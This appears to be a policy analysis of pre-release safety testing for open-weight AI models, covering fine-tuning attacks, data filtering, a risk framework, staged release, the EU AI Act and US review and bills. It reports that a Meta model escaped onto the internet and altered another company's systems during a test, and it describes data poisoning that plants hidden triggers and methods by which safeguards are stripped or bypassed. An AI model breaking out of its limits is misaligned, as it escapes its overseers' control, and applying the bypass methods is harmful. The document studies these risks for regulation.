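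The result can also become outdated. The weights of gpt-oss stay the same, but methods of training and using models improve, so a later attacker may get more out of them than OpenAI did. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever they materially change a model's training, tools or form of release. A developer can do that for its next version, but it can't recall an old one after other people find a way to improve it.

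### Where to set the failing mark

Critics object that any threshold will be unreliable, and small tests certainly are. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated network attack once in ten attempts. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3 to 45 per cent. Thirty successes in 300 attempts would have narrowed the range to about 7 to 14 per cent. UK AISI estimated that one attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, 300 attempts would cost $13,800, which is very little for a company that trains leading models.

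Repeating a safety test more times can't fix every weakness in it. The results show how often the model succeeds with the testers' own prompts and tools, and a better attacker may do better. A model may also misbehave only after a particular trigger, and testers who don't know the trigger could run thousands of attempts without finding it. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and UK AISI in which 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden vulnerability in a language model.

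According to Zhang, Anthropic warned in February 2026 that clearly ruling out the next level of danger "may soon be difficult or impossible" with existing methods. A law requiring proof of safety before release could therefore block every powerful open model, while a law that blocked only models proven dangerous would allow the release of any whose dangers testers had missed.

A margin of safety is a reasonable compromise. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should fail a safety test at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't watch users or block them later. For example, if a government feared a model that could complete the network attack in half its attempts, it might fail an open model that succeeded in one in ten, and allow a closed model with working safeguards a somewhat higher rate. The exact numbers would be arbitrary, as speed limits are, but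 developers could know them in advance.

### Filtering the training data

A developer could pass a worst-case test more easily if its model had never learned the dangerous material. "Unlearning" methods try to remove such knowledge from a finished model, but they tend to hide it instead. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have recovered the knowledge by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

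O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which text related to biological threats had been removed. They used a list of keywords to flag documents and a small AI classifier to check the flagged ones. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of biological threats and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

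The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about biological threats, the subject that had been filtered out. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best of the other methods the researchers compared. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few dozen steps.

That is impressive, but the attack took little compute. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes one H100 chip about nine hours, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Collecting the text would probably be harder, since 300 million tokens is roughly 2,500 books. Filtering would therefore hinder a novice more than a state laboratory that has its own library.

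Someone can also get around the filter without any training. A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still read and reason. When the researchers put the missing information into the prompt, as a search tool would, the models could use it. A test that covered only what the model had memorized would pass a model that became dangerous once somebody connected it to a collection of scientific papers. Worst-case tests should therefore give the model documents and tools as well as extra training.

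Tse and colleagues reviewed later work in November 2026 and still ranked filtering among the most durable defences. They also reported that nobody had established which training material produces which abilities. This may be a particular problem for hacking, because models learn how software breaks from the same code they need to learn how to repair it. Some researchers now try to confine selected abilities to separate modules during training, so that a developer can leave those modules out of the public version, but they have shown this only in small models. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and it is uncertain whether filtering would protect a model of that size equally well.

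### The November 2026 framework

OpenAI's test asked what a modified model could do. The framework by Tse and colleagues also asks who will use the model and how well the people around them can cope. It has four parts:

- **Deployment environment** is where people will run the model, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself.
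- **Enabling capability** is what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do after fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience** is a society's ability to withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what the society can absorb, so the same model can pass in one country and fail in another. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model can turn a published software fix into an attack within a day. In each of two countries, criminals use it to try ten different hospitals a day, and one attempt in ten on an unprotected hospital succeeds. Both governments will tolerate up to 20 break-ins per fix.

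| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Time hospitals take to install the fix | 5 days | 60 days |
| Days on which criminals can attack | 4 | 59 |
| Attempts | 40 | 590 |
| Break-ins | 4 | 59 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

If Country B's hospitals later learned to install fixes in 20 days, the country would have 19 break-ins and the model would pass. Used this way, the test delays a release until defenders are ready, which is close to what Toner wants from her adaptation buffer.

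A model published on Hugging Face becomes available in nearly 200 countries on the same day, but Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society" in the singular. A developer that tested only against a well-prepared country's hospitals would leave less prepared countries with the damage, while one that had to satisfy the least prepared country could publish very little. For break-ins to hospital computers, a government might accept some difference between countries and help the slower ones. That approach would not work for an engineered virus, because an epidemic that starts in the least prepared country can reach all the others.

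The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers release green models in full, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones until they have evaluated them again. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four parts together, with no separate pass mark for each. This could work for a company's internal committee, but it would make a poor law because developers must know in advance what is forbidden. A legislature could borrow the framework's list of considerations but would need to add its own tests and numerical thresholds. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, would also be classifying its own models.

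### Staged release

Staged release means widening access step by step, for instance to security partners first, then to paying customers, then to everyone who wants the weights. The developer can stop at each step, and defenders have time to use the model first. Tse and colleagues also suggest giving vetted researchers access, or letting only approved users download the weights, although weights downloaded this way can easily become public, as the leak of the first LLaMA showed.

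Z.AI followed this pattern when it released GLM-5.3, and it decided for itself when its evaluations were complete. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox fixes. This finding suggests that releasing a model in stages achieves little unless some evaluation result would stop the next stage. It doesn't prove that Z.AI's evaluations were bad, because the company may have known about this ability and judged it acceptable.

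The Manhattan Institute would reward staged release. The leading American laboratories would get the exemption from competition law that they want if they published capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed a risk evaluation by people independent of the developer. Start-ups would gain an alternative to Chinese models. But a fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model on time, so the agreement would need to let them miss the date.

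### The EU AI Act

The European Union already has binding rules for open models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and share information with companies that build on them. Developers are exempt from these duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

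The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

The EU limit of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in California's vetoed bill and China's draft, so it covers more of the models that people are arguing about. The largest released Chinese models used about twice the EU limit. Small companies will rarely reach it, and a university training a modest model will not. At the $2 per chip-hour that Hyperstack charges for H100s, with the chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million. This largely answers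 the objection that testing would crush small developers, since a company that can spend $14 million on one training run can probably afford to test the result.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger because a distilled model can have dangerous skills without crossing the limit. It is better used to decide which models to test than which to fail, and the Commission's power to designate smaller models is a sensible backup.

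People who modify a model are harder to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts a student who fine-tunes a model for Welsh, but also someone who strips out the safeguards, which takes far less compute than that. This is another reason to make the original developer test the effects of modification before release.

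The Act doesn't require official approval before a developer publishes a model. Under a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, developers decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues note that the code puts more weight on safeguards before release for open models, because they are so difficult to monitor afterwards. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask them to withdraw or recall a model, but recalling published weights would remove only the official copy, not the copies other people hold.

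### The American review

The US government tests models before release under agreements with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

President Trump ordered a broader voluntary programme on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a government that wanted to bar models that fail safety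 tests would need some other authority, preferably a new law.

The test for covered models considers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even though the argument for restricting release is strongest in biology.

Press reports agree that the US frontier model review excludes open-weight models, but they differ on which ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described an exemption for open models made by American companies. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials told companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would not face testing either. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report in The Standard, described a review of closed models only.

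The exclusion does not appear to have been officially confirmed. The executive order never mentions open weights. A White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The exclusion is probable because several outlets reported it, but they relied on unnamed sources.

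MacCarthy uses Meta to show the problem with exempting open-weight models from review. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be odd to review 1.1 but exempt 1.2, since Meta could not switch off a model after publishing its weights, as it could with a closed one.

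A better argument for testing closed models first is that NTIA regarded them as good indicators of what open models would later be able to do, so testing them can warn officials months ahead. But open models don't improve evenly across capabilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading models in hacking than in general ability, and a review of closed models alone would have missed that.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished making it. His argument would count against writing specific test questions into a statute, but a statute could specify who runs the tests, how long they may take and how a developer appeals, while testers update the questions.

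### Secrecy and political misuse

A government could also use a safety test to punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. The order that took Anthropic's Fable off the market in June shows how much power officials can exert without a public standard. Senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) and warned that it gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

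A secret standard makes such abuse harder to detect. Stan (2026) objects in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

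Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train models on published questions and attackers might learn from them. But the government could still publish the abilities it tests for, the failing mark, the deadline for a decision and the reasons for each refusal. A court could then check whether officials had applied the same standard to Moonshot and Meta.

Independent testers would also help, depending on who controls them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body would know the technology well. But if the largest closed developers ran it, they would be judging the open models that undercut their prices, so the body would need members from universities and open-model companies.

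Six companies have accepted limited outside scrutiny under a voluntary White House accord signed in September 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Meta and Nvidia publish open models, which auditors could also examine. Agreeing to these deadlines does not commit any company to withhold a model that an auditor finds dangerous.

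### Bills in Congress

Several bills would make testing compulsory. The Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors, according to Just Security. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The senators' bill would cover open releases, but it wouldn't automatically bar a model that did badly in the tests.

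Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Leadership Now Project, the business group that wants mandatory incident reporting, has asked Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

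"Pre-deployment evaluation" can refer to tests for discrimination as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act as an example of a bill that would require such evaluation. That bill is mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so its tests would not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

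| Rule | Models covered | Open weights | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Included | A request to reduce the risk or withdraw the model; fines |
| US voluntary review | Models with advanced cyber abilities | Reportedly excluded | No legal penalty |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Included | No automatic bar; refusing the test brings fines |
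| Tse and colleagues' framework | Open models near the frontier | Its only subject | The developer suspends the release |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to put their models through a test before release, but none of these rules makes passing an independent test a fixed condition of publication. The bill's computing limit would also have exempted every Chinese model released by October 2026. MacCarthy wants Congress to name open-weight models explicitly in any compulsory programme, which would at least prevent them from being exempted by omission. Congress should also decide what counts as failing.

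### Developers who ignore the test

A foreign company can release a model without US approval. Just Security argues that the United States could still require models to pass safety tests before they are sold in its market, and that China already has a similar rule. Foreign and domestic developers must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China about their content controls before offering a model to the Chinese public. China would therefore find it hard to object in principle to a screening requirement. American officials would still need ways to enforce a refusal against copies already in circulation.

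Just Security suggests that a neutral international agency might eventually do the testing, which would require governments to agree on common tests. Until then, a developer that doesn't need American customers has little reason to submit its models early.

Yet testers need a developer's cooperation more for an open model than for a closed one. A worst-case test requires the weights, so that testers can retrain the model as an attacker would. A hosted preview, like the one UK AISI and CAISI used for K3, is not enough for this. If a developer won't share the weights in advance, testers have to wait for the public release.
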